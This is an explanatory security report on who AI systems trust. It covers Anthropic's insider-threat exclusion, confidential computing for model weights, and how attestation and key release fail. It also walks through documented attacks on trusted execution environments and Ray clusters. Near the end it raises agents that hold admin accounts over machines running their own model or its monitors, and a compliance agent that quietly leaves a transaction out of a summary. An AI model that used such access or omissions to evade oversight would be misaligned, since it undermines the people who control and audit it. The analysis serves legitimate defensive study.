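All of this assumes that "insider" means an employee of the AI company. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked about employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude for customers. These employees are operators in this report's sense, and Anthropic neither hires nor supervises them.

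Habryka noted that the standard's scope includes corporate espionage teams. He argued that because Claude is available in many of the providers' regions, its weights must be in many of their data centres. A senior executive at a provider could order staff to alter access logs, or to redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access to a machine could then extract the weights without too much difficulty. If that is right, Anthropic probably couldn't keep its promise to withstand such an attack.

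He thought such a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He also didn't think using their data centres was especially reckless. He wanted the written commitment to match what Anthropic was doing.

Two people from Anthropic replied, including Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer. He wrote that ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, and that the company had made no exceptions for cloud providers. Habryka asked whether this meant that a provider couldn't extract the weights even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. Clinton's two answers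 are compatible only because a provider's data centre can fully meet a standard that doesn't cover the provider's executives.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also wrote that the attack was out of scope. He doubted that the providers had teams for stealing from their partners or that executives would approve such a plan. He cited CISA's broad definition of "insider" and argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work. He added that a company has its own motives for keeping the number of such people small.

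Habryka replied that he and others he asked had read the footnote as excluding 50 to 100 people. He thought Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000. If each person had a hypothetical, independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be between 0.5% and 1% for the smaller group and between 18% and 26% for the larger. Karnofsky rejected the larger estimate. He expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders in the category, and he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to weights.

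By then Habryka and Karnofsky were using different definitions of an insider. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which Habryka took to include anyone who could log in to the machines or walk up to them. Karnofsky had understood it to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wrote that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote was worded that way. His reading excludes fewer people, but it weakens the reply to Habryka's original charge. Under it, a data-centre manager with no authorised access to weights is not a sophisticated insider, so if he stole them for his employer, the theft would be the work of a corporate espionage team, which is in scope.

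The text favours Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees" and covered partners' data centres in a separate clause, which requires it to document how models meet the ASL-3 criteria there. CISA's definition of "insider" doesn't settle what the word means in a document that ties it to employees. A commenter who searched the RAND report for the word found that nearly every mention of insider threats concerned employees, although one passage gave employees only as an example.

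Whether the attack would work depends partly on the attacker's access. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its staff can maintain the servers it rents out only through a limited set of logged administrative commands. AWS says that none of these commands gives access to customer data and that no operator can bypass the restriction. It accepts that this sometimes prevents its engineers from diagnosing a fault on the machine where it occurs. If the design works as AWS claims, it stops an engineer who misuses an ordinary maintenance account. Habryka was more concerned about people who could open the machine or had an executive's help to bypass normal procedures. Karnofsky guessed that people with a login but no authorised access to the weights would struggle to extract them, but he wasn't confident.

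### Version 3 of the policy

Habryka suggested that Anthropic state an exception for major cloud providers or, failing that, replace "insider" with another word or at least define it. Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. He also said the dispute had added to his doubts about putting so much detail in it, because it is hard to know in advance which precautions will matter most.

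The next version, 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic describes it as a comprehensive rewrite, under which the company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of detailed goals and periodic Risk Reports on its deployed models. Its public summaries of versions 3.0 to 3.3 (May 2026) mention neither human insiders nor a definition of the term. However, one goal in the Roadmap is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This would cover employees with access to weights, whom footnote 11 excluded, but it is a plan to detect misuse and doesn't commit Anthropic to preventing theft.

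The consequences of falling short also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that it met ASL-3 when a model required it, so how it defined "insider" could in principle decide whether a model stayed on sale. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that the company no longer promises to pause development if it thinks its models are unsafe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to legislation or a treaty, which hadn't happened. Karnofsky's explanation was that the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments.

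The same pressure could apply to a list of attackers. A company has a reason to exclude someone from the list if including them might force it to withdraw a product. Removing the penalty makes it easier for Anthropic to be candid about which insiders it can't stop, but also gives it less reason to stop them. This makes outside checks important. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on the policy, has been able to request outside review of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. A reviewer with enough access could find out how many people at Anthropic and its cloud providers can reach the weights, which neither Greenblatt nor Habryka could do.

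## Running AI models on machines whose operator is not trusted

If a cloud provider's engineers can't read a model's weights, it matters less whether they count as insiders. Confidential computing aims to prevent such access by running software inside a trusted execution environment. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, applies this approach to inference (running a trained model to get answers).

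Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, is not yet practical for AI inference, according to the guide. The prompts and weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and confidential computing is designed to keep the readable copies in an area the host's software can't reach.

### From startup to decrypted weights

Suppose the example company moves its model server into a confidential virtual machine on the same rented hardware. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that never leaves the chip. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD calls it SEV-SNP. A provider's engineer who reads that memory from the host sees only ciphertext. The hardware also detects tampering, such as restoring an old copy of a memory page, and disables the debugging features that would let an administrator watch the program run.

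Memory encryption would do little to protect prompts if the host could load an altered model server that leaked them. Before the guest's operating system starts, the processor therefore computes a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the software, called a measurement. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) proposes a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters in which the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the initial files and the user programs. The host can still load altered software, but changing any of these components changes the fingerprint, so the host can't make the altered version produce the approved one.

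To check the measurement through attestation, a remote party sends the virtual machine a random number. The machine returns a report containing that number, the measurement and a public key it has just generated. The hardware signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to the chip maker. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The public key ties the report to this virtual machine, because the matching private key exists only in its encrypted memory.

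The company can now deliver the weights, which until this point sit encrypted on the provider's ordinary storage. The virtual machine sends its report to a key management service. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the public key in the report and sends it back. The rule for releasing the key looks roughly like this:

release the key only if (signature is valid) and (random number matches) and (v ≥ v_min) and (m ∈ L)

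Here v is the version of the chip's security firmware, v_min the oldest acceptable version, m the measurement and L the list of approved measurements. The conditions on the signature and the random number rely on cryptography, but the other two depend on settings that somebody has to administer.

A startup measurement also misses anything the machine downloads later. In Kubernetes this includes the container image, the package that holds the application. Asad and colleagues solve this by putting a list of permitted images, or a key for checking the customer's signature on them, inside the software that the processor measures. A machine with the right measurement will reject an unapproved image.

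Large models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory, so the weights would be exposed there without further protection. NVIDIA's H100 and later chips have a confidential mode to protect them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this mode encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU, and any links between GPUs. The GPU produces its own attestation report in addition to the processor's, and releases its session keys only after the whole chain passes verification. Companies can also attach an ordinary GPU to a protected virtual machine, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

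### One request, seen from the host

Suppose a doctor uses the company's service to summarise a patient's medical history. The doctor's software checks an attestation report and encrypts the prompt with the public key in the report, so only the measured virtual machine can decrypt the prompt. An administrator with full control of the host would see the following.

| Stage | What happens | What the host administrator sees |
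|---|---|---|
| Startup | The host loads the model server and the processor measures it | The program, which should contain no secrets |
| Key release | The virtual machine proves what it is running and receives the key | Encrypted messages to and from the key service |
| Loading | The virtual machine copies in the weights and decrypts them | An encrypted file, whose size suggests how large the model is |
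| Request | The doctor's encrypted prompt arrives | When it arrived, from where, and how long it is |
| Computation | The processor and GPU produce an answer | Encrypted memory and traffic, how busy the machine is, and some patterns of memory use |
| Answer | The virtual machine encrypts the answer and sends it | The answer's length and timing |
| Logging | The model server records what it did | Anything the program writes outside the virtual machine without encrypting it |

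Whether the provider can read users' requests depends on where the encryption ends. Many web services decrypt traffic when it enters the provider's network and then pass it on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow for this arrangement, but it lets the provider read the prompts, so only the weights stay confidential.

Patterns of memory use leak information. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* describes a research tool that runs on the host and traces which parts of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine accesses, down to individual cache lines. The trace doesn't contain the data itself, but it reveals something about a program's inputs when they determine which addresses the program looks up. AMD regards such techniques as known and outside its threat model, and recommends that developers write code that avoids the problem.

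Logging is more mundane and probably easier to get wrong. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its reference architecture for confidential virtual machines, states that the design doesn't protect against an application that logs its own users' prompts. A forgotten line of debugging code could write the patient's history to a file that the provider's staff can open.

### Four designs and the parties they trust

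The NVIDIA architecture assigns responsibilities to seven parties, including a platform operator who runs the machines but is not trusted with readable weights, keys or memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic start from the simpler rule that the model's owner, the user and the service provider each treat the others as potential attackers. Asad and colleagues, who work for Confidential.ai, the developer of C8s, go further than most by distrusting both the cloud provider's operators and those employed by the business that runs the service.

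Apple built Private Cloud Compute for requests that its phones and computers can't handle themselves. VentureBeat summarises its requirements: the servers use personal data only to answer the request and never retain it, technology enforces the guarantees, attackers can't single out one user without a broad and detectable attack, and outside researchers can check the claims. No interface may bypass the protections, even during an emergency. In a statement quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple says it left out remote login and interactive debugging. Its engineers accept that they can't log in to a broken server to find out what went wrong. In other designs, the need for this kind of recovery access is used to justify trusting administrators.

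In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the requirements remain the same. But some protections weren't in place at the announcement, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported, and Apple planned to add them during the test period.

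| Design | Kept away from readable data | Approves the software | Controls the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The service provider, and everything outside the trusted execution environment | Model owner and provider together, or an open-source project | Depends on where the key service runs |
| NVIDIA | Platform operator | Model provider | A separate key-release authority |
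| C8s | Cloud provider, Kubernetes control plane, and the service's own operators | Whoever signs the list of approved images | An attested service, normally together with the customer's own key service |
| Apple | Apple's and Google's staff | Apple | On Google Cloud, a separate confidential virtual machine holds them |

All four designs depend on chip makers, and each moves the power to expose data to people who may never touch the machine.

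### Whoever administers key release

An attacker who can edit the key release policy can bypass the trusted execution environment. In an example from the Pattern Labs and Anthropic guide, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon, rewrites the policy and decrypts the stored weights. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never interacts with an attested machine.

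The guide considers two other places to run the key service. If the owner runs it on its own machine, an attacker in the cloud account can't rewrite the policy, but the owner's engineers have to write the attestation checks correctly themselves. If it runs inside the trusted execution environment, the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this second option, but it is awkward in practice because some of these environments have no permanent storage for a key. For particularly risky models, the guide also suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Splitting a key among several holders is another way to avoid relying on one administrator.

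Carelessness alone can cause a breach. Suppose the company finds a serious bug in version 3 of its model server and replaces it with version 4, but nobody removes version 3 from the approved list. An attacker who controls the host can start version 3, which will still receive the key because its measurement is valid, and then exploit the bug. The guide calls this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is another name for a trusted execution environment).

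C8s is meant to work without trusting its operators. An engineer with full control of the Kubernetes cluster can tell a machine to start a program that copies prompts, but the machine won't run it unless it's on a signed list. In an ordinary cluster, permission to create a "deployment" would be enough to run that program. In Asad and colleagues' design, the operator checks the central certificate service once, by hand, and signs the first list. They describe this as the architecture's only step that involves a human. But later versions of the list also need the operator's signature, so the operator keeps the power to approve software for as long as the cluster exists.

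A hostile holder of the signing key could approve a program that leaks prompts. C8s makes this partly visible, because anyone can retrieve the current list and the previous one. But after two more updates the bad version would no longer appear, and a checker who hadn't saved a copy would have missed it. Asad and colleagues leave a permanent history for future work. The owner of the weights is better protected than the user, because in the recommended mode the owner's own key service also checks the attestation report and can refuse to release the key.

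In NVIDIA's design, the key-release authority has no administrative access to the host by default, so a host administrator needs an accomplice, or a second stolen account, to read the weights through normal controls. NVIDIA still lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design can't stop.

### Whoever writes the software

The model server must decrypt prompts and weights to run the model, so its developer could make it leak them, and attestation would still correctly show that the approved program was running. NVIDIA's architecture is not designed to protect against a malicious image supplied by the model provider, so the hardware would not keep such an image from leaking a doctor's prompt.

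Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all the parties read the source code. Whoever compiles the code could still add something to the program. With a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file, each party can check for this by building the program separately and comparing the result with the published one. These measures shift some trust from the author to the reviewers, who have to notice flaws that may be well hidden. The parties also still have to trust the compilers and third-party libraries, which an attacker could corrupt before any of the parties receive them.

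Apple relies on publication as well. Its devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and the company promises to publish all of that software for inspection, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). Google therefore can't substitute its own version. Apple could still approve a harmful version, but having to do so in a form that outside researchers could examine would discourage it.

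### The chip maker and the off switch

Attestation can be trusted only if its keys are secure. Anyone who could misuse the chip maker's root key, or extract the signing key from a chip, could produce a report for software that never ran. To reduce this risk on Google Cloud, Apple requires at least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data. It also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware in the fleet, which makes it harder to add an altered server undetected.

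The operator can still stop the service in any of these designs, and NVIDIA's architecture explicitly relies on the operator for availability. The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* adds that the operator is trusted to keep sensitive content out of the logs.

An interruption can also weaken confidentiality indirectly. The certificate service in C8s runs as several copies that keep their shared signing key only in protected memory. If every copy stops at once, the key is lost and the operator has to repeat the manual setup. A hostile administrator who can shut down machines could therefore force a repeat of this setup, when the cluster depends most on a person checking the evidence properly.

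### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In 2025, researchers disclosed several physical attacks on trusted execution environments, all using a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. Battering RAM, from a team at KU Leuven, used a module costing less than 50 euros and needed only limited access to the motherboard. WireTap, by a separate group, attacked Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

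TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere disclosed that October, extended the approach to current servers with DDR5 memory. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. An outsider would have to gain that control, but a hostile host administrator already has it.

The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines with trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the contents of one machine's memory, because the attacker can forge a report that a protected environment is running, and a key service that accepts the report will release the weights. The researchers also used the stolen keys against NVIDIA's confidential mode, which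 let them run unprotected AI workloads that appeared to be protected.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD does address flaws within its threat model. For example, it released mitigations for one that could let a malicious hypervisor corrupt data inside a guest (*SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*). In December 2025, it also issued updates against another out-of-scope attack that needed physical access, as an extra precaution (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

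The memory attacks are harder to fix because they share a cause in the hardware. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that current server chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way each time, so an observer can compare the encrypted values. An older Intel design for consumer computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

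The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who worries about a remote engineer misusing an account, since that person can't attach anything to a memory slot. It is much less reassuring to a customer who worries about the cloud company itself. Asad and colleagues trust the provider not to tamper with the hardware but distrust the hypervisor's operator, while acknowledging that the two are usually the same company. A provider's executive who ordered a theft, the case Habryka raised about Anthropic's weights, would have both staff with access to the hardware and staff who run the hypervisor. At its two highest levels, RAND also calls for trusted execution environments that include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say they don't promise this protection in their current products.

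Attestation can confirm that a genuine AMD or Intel chip is running certain software, but not whether the chip is in a data centre guarded against physical attacks or in a thief's home. Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for that chip's unique identifier. A key service can then check that the identifier in the attestation report matches the one in the certificate. In his prototype the check added about five milliseconds on Intel machines. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD already lets registered cloud providers sign reports with a key that identifies them.

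This would stop a thief from passing off his own server as Google's. Sakurai leaves out attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, so the customer again relies on the operator's guards, locks and purchasing department. Physical security doesn't help if an attacker can get the signing secrets through software. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's technology, lists a 2026 paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, about a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation key on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips.

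### What a measurement says about a model

Even with perfect hardware, attestation shows which software a machine loaded, not how a model running on it will behave. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) states this limit as an assumption. The paper presents Omega, a system that runs AI agents inside a confidential virtual machine on a cloud whose operator isn't trusted. Models, developers' prompts, tools and other agents start out untrusted, and Omega measures them before they can influence an agent. Once a component passes, "we assume it behaves according to its attested measurement", and the design doesn't defend against the component being compromised later.

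A reviewer can read an ordinary program's source code, work out what the program should do, and use the measurement to confirm that the same program is running. But a model's measurement identifies a file of billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers and work out what the model will do with the next prompt. A model that reliably follows its instructions and one that sometimes ignores them would both pass the check if both were on the approved list.

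Measuring a model is still useful because attestation can show that the company is serving the weights an evaluator tested, not a cheaper or altered version. The test results then apply to the model being served, but only for what the tests covered. An agent also reads documents and messages that arrive after the measurement, and these can change its behavior without changing anything that was measured.

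Bodea and colleagues rely on this assumption only in part. Their threat model includes attackers who exploit weaknesses in how models behave, so Omega runs agents at the lowest of three hardware-enforced privilege levels. It checks their tool calls and messages against a policy, and the agents cannot interfere with the checks. It also keeps a log that reveals tampering. In their tests, the policies blocked a range of known attacks while the agents continued to work. Attestation can confirm that these limits on the agents are in place.

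These protections can't ensure that an agent uses its permissions well. One of the paper's examples is an agent that reads confidential employee records and writes summaries for a compliance team. A policy can stop the agent from sending the records to an unapproved service, but it is much less likely to catch a summary that goes to the right person and leaves out the one transaction that mattered. The cloud provider's administrator couldn't catch the omission either, because the encryption that keeps him from reading the records also keeps him from seeing what the agent does with them.

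## How written trust assumptions fail

Even a design that distrusts the cloud provider trusts somebody, such as whoever signs the list of approved software. Writing that trust down lets other people examine it, but the assumption can still fail. An outsider may take over a trusted account, or readers may misjudge who belongs to a trusted category. Two organisations may each assume that the other has accounted for the same person. A deployment may differ from the one the designer imagined, and a trusted role may pass to someone nobody has assessed.

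### An outsider takes over a trusted account

A threat model that leaves out administrators because they are assumed to be honest also leaves out anyone who steals an administrator's password, since software can check the account but not the person using it. Nobody works out how much damage an administrator's account could do, so the design doesn't limit the powers a thief would get.

The assumption therefore holds only if every administrator is reliable and nobody else uses their accounts. In the earlier invented example, each of 20 administrators was 99% likely to be reliable, so the chance that all of them were reliable was about 82%. If each account also has an independent 2% chance of being stolen over the same period, the chance that the assumption holds for all 20 falls to (0.99 × 0.98)²⁰, or about 55%.

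Fireworks AI, a platform that developers use to build and host AI applications, detected an intrusion of this kind on 6 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an outsider used internal credentials to reach the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. Environment variables are settings where such platforms store customers' passwords and keys. Fireworks found no evidence that the outsider reached models, training data or queries. Infobae doesn't report whose credentials these were or how the outsider got them. Their owner may not have had the title of administrator, but permission to read customers' stored keys is privileged access regardless of job title.

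Stolen keys can cause harm well beyond the platform that held them. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported incidents in October and early November, though it found no common flaw and couldn't attribute them all to one group. It also traced the keys of two companies that had used one of the platforms. The thieves tested the keys with a single query within 30 minutes of getting them. One company's key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day until the fourth day, when about 800,000 calls arrived in 30 hours. Wiz estimated that the two cases cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

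A threat model can catch this gap by including, for each trusted role, a stranger who controls that role's account. A security team would then have reason to ask questions that it might not ask if it assumed only that staff are honest, such as why any internal credential needs to read customers' keys. It would also have reason to set an alert for the first use of a key from an unfamiliar address. In the case Wiz traced, such an alert would have left about three days to replace the key before the heavy use began.

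### A category covers more people than its readers expect

Words such as "administrator" and "insider" seem clear, but two people can disagree about whether they apply to the same account. Habryka thought the insider exclusion in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as Karnofsky read it, covered far more people than he had expected from the wording. Readers tend to picture a typical member of a category, such as a senior engineer, but the risk depends on everyone the definition includes. If the definition is based on access, the category also grows whenever someone grants access to another person, even if nobody edits the document.

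A written trust assumption is clearer when it lists the teams with privileged access. NVIDIA counts cluster, host, storage, network and support teams among those with privileged access to its confidential-computing platform, and many readers would have forgotten the support team. Such lists go out of date, so it is safer to generate the names of the people and programs with access from the access-control system and publish at least the total, with a date.

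Authors can also test their wording before publishing it. Two colleagues who didn't write the definition could each sort the same 20 accounts into insiders and outsiders, then compare answers. Habryka and Karnofsky would have disagreed about a data-centre technician with no authorised access to the weights.

### Provider and customer each leave someone to the other

Suppose the example company and its cloud provider each have a written threat model that is reasonable by itself. The provider guards against outsiders and against its own staff entering customers' machines without permission, but it trusts customers' administrators to decide who may enter. The company guards against outsiders and its own staff, but it trusts the provider's administrators.

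A company's model server keeps crashing, so a platform engineer asks the company's infrastructure provider for help and approves a login for one of the provider's support engineers. The provider records the approval but not what the support engineer does, because it relies on customers to supervise anyone they let in. The company's alerts ignore the provider's support accounts, because the company relies on the provider to supervise its own staff. The support engineer, or a thief using his account, can now copy the model's weights with nobody watching.

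| Who might copy the weights | Provider's design | Company's design | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | Attacker | Attacker | Both |
| A provider's engineer who enters without permission | Attacker | Trusted | Provider |
| A company engineer who misuses his own account | Trusted | Attacker | Company |
| A provider's support engineer whom the company let in | Trusted, because the company approved the login | Trusted, because he works for the provider | Nobody |

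Each document looks correct on its own, so a reviewer would find the gap in the last row only by comparing the two and asking who supervises each person. NVIDIA publishes a table close to what this comparison requires, listing what its design trusts each party to do and what it withholds from them. For logging, for example, the data owner decides what the service may record, the application developer writes the logging to match, and the platform operator keeps sensitive content out of its own logs.

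The third row is also riskier for the provider than it looks, because almost anyone may be able to become a customer's administrator. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, by the security company Praetorian, describes a test of a machine-learning platform using a free trial account that took minutes to create. The account could run code that reached the provider's internal services and databases. Praetorian sells such tests, and outsiders can't check its story because it doesn't name the client. Still, its advice to treat every user as a possible attacker is sensible for a platform with open registration.

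The closest documented case of a gap between provider and customer involves monitoring software. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security company Lava ran scans between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers on which anyone on the internet could read the output of an NVIDIA monitoring program without logging in. The output showed which GPUs a server had and how busy they were. On about a quarter of the servers, a stranger could also overload the program until it crashed, which might slow the AI workloads on the same machine.

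Some of these servers belonged to customers of GPU cloud providers. One provider, Voltage Park, confirmed that customers had installed every copy of the program that Lava found on its cloud, and its security team contacted those customers. Lava first suspected that operators had misconfigured the debugging feature behind the crashes, but then reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official, unmodified package. In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava co-founder Yakir Kadkoda says providers are growing faster than they can secure their systems, while customers "often don't know exactly what they're inheriting or exposing". Nobody has published what the providers and customers assumed about each other, so the case shows a gap in practice but doesn't show that two written exclusions caused it.

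### The deployment does not match the assumed environment

Ray is open-source software for running Python and machine-learning programs across a cluster. Until late 2025 it had no built-in login, so anyone who could reach its dashboard over the network could run programs on the cluster. Ray's *Security* documentation page states that Ray "expects to run in a safe network environment and to act upon trusted code", and platform providers have to supply that safe network. Like a Common Criteria certificate, this is a conditional guarantee, and it does not cover a cluster on the open internet.

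In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, fixed four. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale declined to call the fifth, Ray's lack of a login, a vulnerability or even a bug. It reasoned that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the security boundary. It also feared that users would rely too heavily on a login and neglect network security. But it acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release.

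In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been targeting Ray clusters left reachable from the internet since at least 5 September 2023. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines. Most contained cryptocurrency miners or tools that let the attackers return. The clusters also held database passwords, keys to OpenAI accounts and login keys for other machines. In one case, the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes was running with administrator permissions, so mistakenly exposing the cluster to the internet could also give an outsider those permissions.

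Users who hadn't read the documentation were only partly to blame. Oligo Security found that Ray's own guide to running on Kubernetes encouraged people to make the dashboard available on all of a machine's network connections, which is safe only behind a strict firewall. Industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know the dashboard could accept programs.

Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool that checks from outside whether a cluster's ports are open. The company warned that a clean result was no guarantee, because a firewall might forward traffic through a port that the tool hadn't checked.

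In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) of Oligo report a second campaign, discovered in early November 2025, that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers exploited the same lack of a login, then had Ray's own scheduler run their software on every machine in a cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, though they also give the figure as over 200,000 elsewhere in the article. The count includes some decoys set up to attract attackers and does not show how many servers were compromised.

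Later that month Anyscale added a login based on a secret token. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, concedes that relying on network access had been "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". Ray's *Token Authentication* lists the feature as disabled by default. According to a later guide from Ray, version 2.59 turns it on for local clusters and version 2.61 for all others. The whole cluster shares one token, which never expires, and anyone who steals it can run programs as any trusted user could.

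A cluster that nobody could reach from the internet could still be on an unsafe network. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that on 17 August 2026, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a different Ray flaw and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it. If a developer opened a malicious web page, the page could send commands to Ray through the browser without the developer knowing. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reports that the attack could also reach other Ray installations nearby on the network. Assuming that the network was safe therefore meant trusting every web page that a developer inside it might visit. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes the flaw to the "longstanding decision" not to require a login.

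Regular scans from outside would have caught the exposed clusters in both campaigns, but not the route through the browser. A platform can also enforce the assumption, as Red Hat's does by automatically applying network isolation and authentication to every Ray cluster. Unlike a written assumption, this protects developers who have never read Ray's security page.

### A new holder takes over an old role

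An organisation may have good evidence that its administrators are honest, such as background checks and years of supervision. That evidence concerns particular people, but the written assumption usually names only their role. If the organisation hires a contractor for night-time maintenance, or gives a platform engineer's account to an AI agent, none of the evidence applies to the new administrator. The wording "administrators are not hostile" stays the same, so nobody has an obvious reason to review it.

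An inventory that lists two machines as "model server" can miss an important difference in what they can do. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (2026) describes a survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys of machines running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. More than 48% advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code and use other systems. The researchers write that this changes the threat model, because a server that only generates text can produce harmful content, while one with tools can carry out privileged operations. The survey doesn't show how many of the servers gained tools after someone had assessed them, so it is only indirect evidence that organisations overlook such changes.

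Writing the evidence next to the assumption would help. An entry might read, "Administrators are not hostile, because we vetted these eight people; review whenever an account changes hands." Handing one of the accounts to a program would then clearly break the assumption, because the vetting covered only those eight people.

### Whether a written exclusion is better than a silent one

Explicit threat models may still be better than silence despite these failures. Critics can check and dispute a written exclusion, whereas an unwritten one may come to light only after an attack. Anthropic's standard supports this view. Greenblatt and Habryka could challenge the exclusion of insiders only because Anthropic had published it, and Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification.

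Ray gives the argument more mixed support. Anyscale stated its position clearly enough for researchers to dispute it, and within days of the flaws' publication the company promised to add a login. But it took almost two years to do so, and the number of exposed servers rose enormously in the meantime. The people who most needed to know about the assumption were setting up clusters from templates and probably never saw it.

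The written assumption also made the danger harder to notice. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the US government vulnerability database's entry for the missing login, is labeled "Disputed" and records Anyscale's view that the report is irrelevant because the documentation rules out uncontrolled networks. Oligo Security found that many security scanners ignored disputed entries, so a team could scan its systems and get no warning. If the documentation had not mentioned networks, Anyscale would have had weaker grounds to dispute the report, and the warning might have reached more users. Even so, the assumption was worth writing down, because users who read it had clear instructions for protecting themselves.

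Anyscale's worry about false confidence was reasonable in principle, since a weak login can tempt people to neglect their firewalls. But by March 2024, many users had clearly neglected them even without a login. Anyscale had documented its assumption for users and treated the resulting exposures as their misconfiguration, but neither made the networks safe.

A written exclusion helps more if someone can test the assumption behind it. A company can try to connect to its Ray dashboard from outside every day to check whether strangers can reach it, but it has no comparable test for whether an administrator is hostile. Publishing the assumption that administrators aren't hostile lets critics argue about whether it is reasonable, but they can't readily find out whether it is true.

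## When an AI system administers its own infrastructure

Companies can't test human administrators for hostility, but they have long experience of employing people, and the courts punish some who steal. Companies have much less basis for trusting AI agents, which now hold some of the same accounts. Suppose the example company gives an agent a platform engineer's account for overnight maintenance. The machines it maintains include the ones that run the agent's own model.

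### How much access agents have

Most of the published figures are self-reported by Anthropic and describe its own staff and products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that a year earlier the company would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that this level of access is now "routine". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds that staff were using Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, for research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. An agent that works on security systems may be working on the systems that monitor it.

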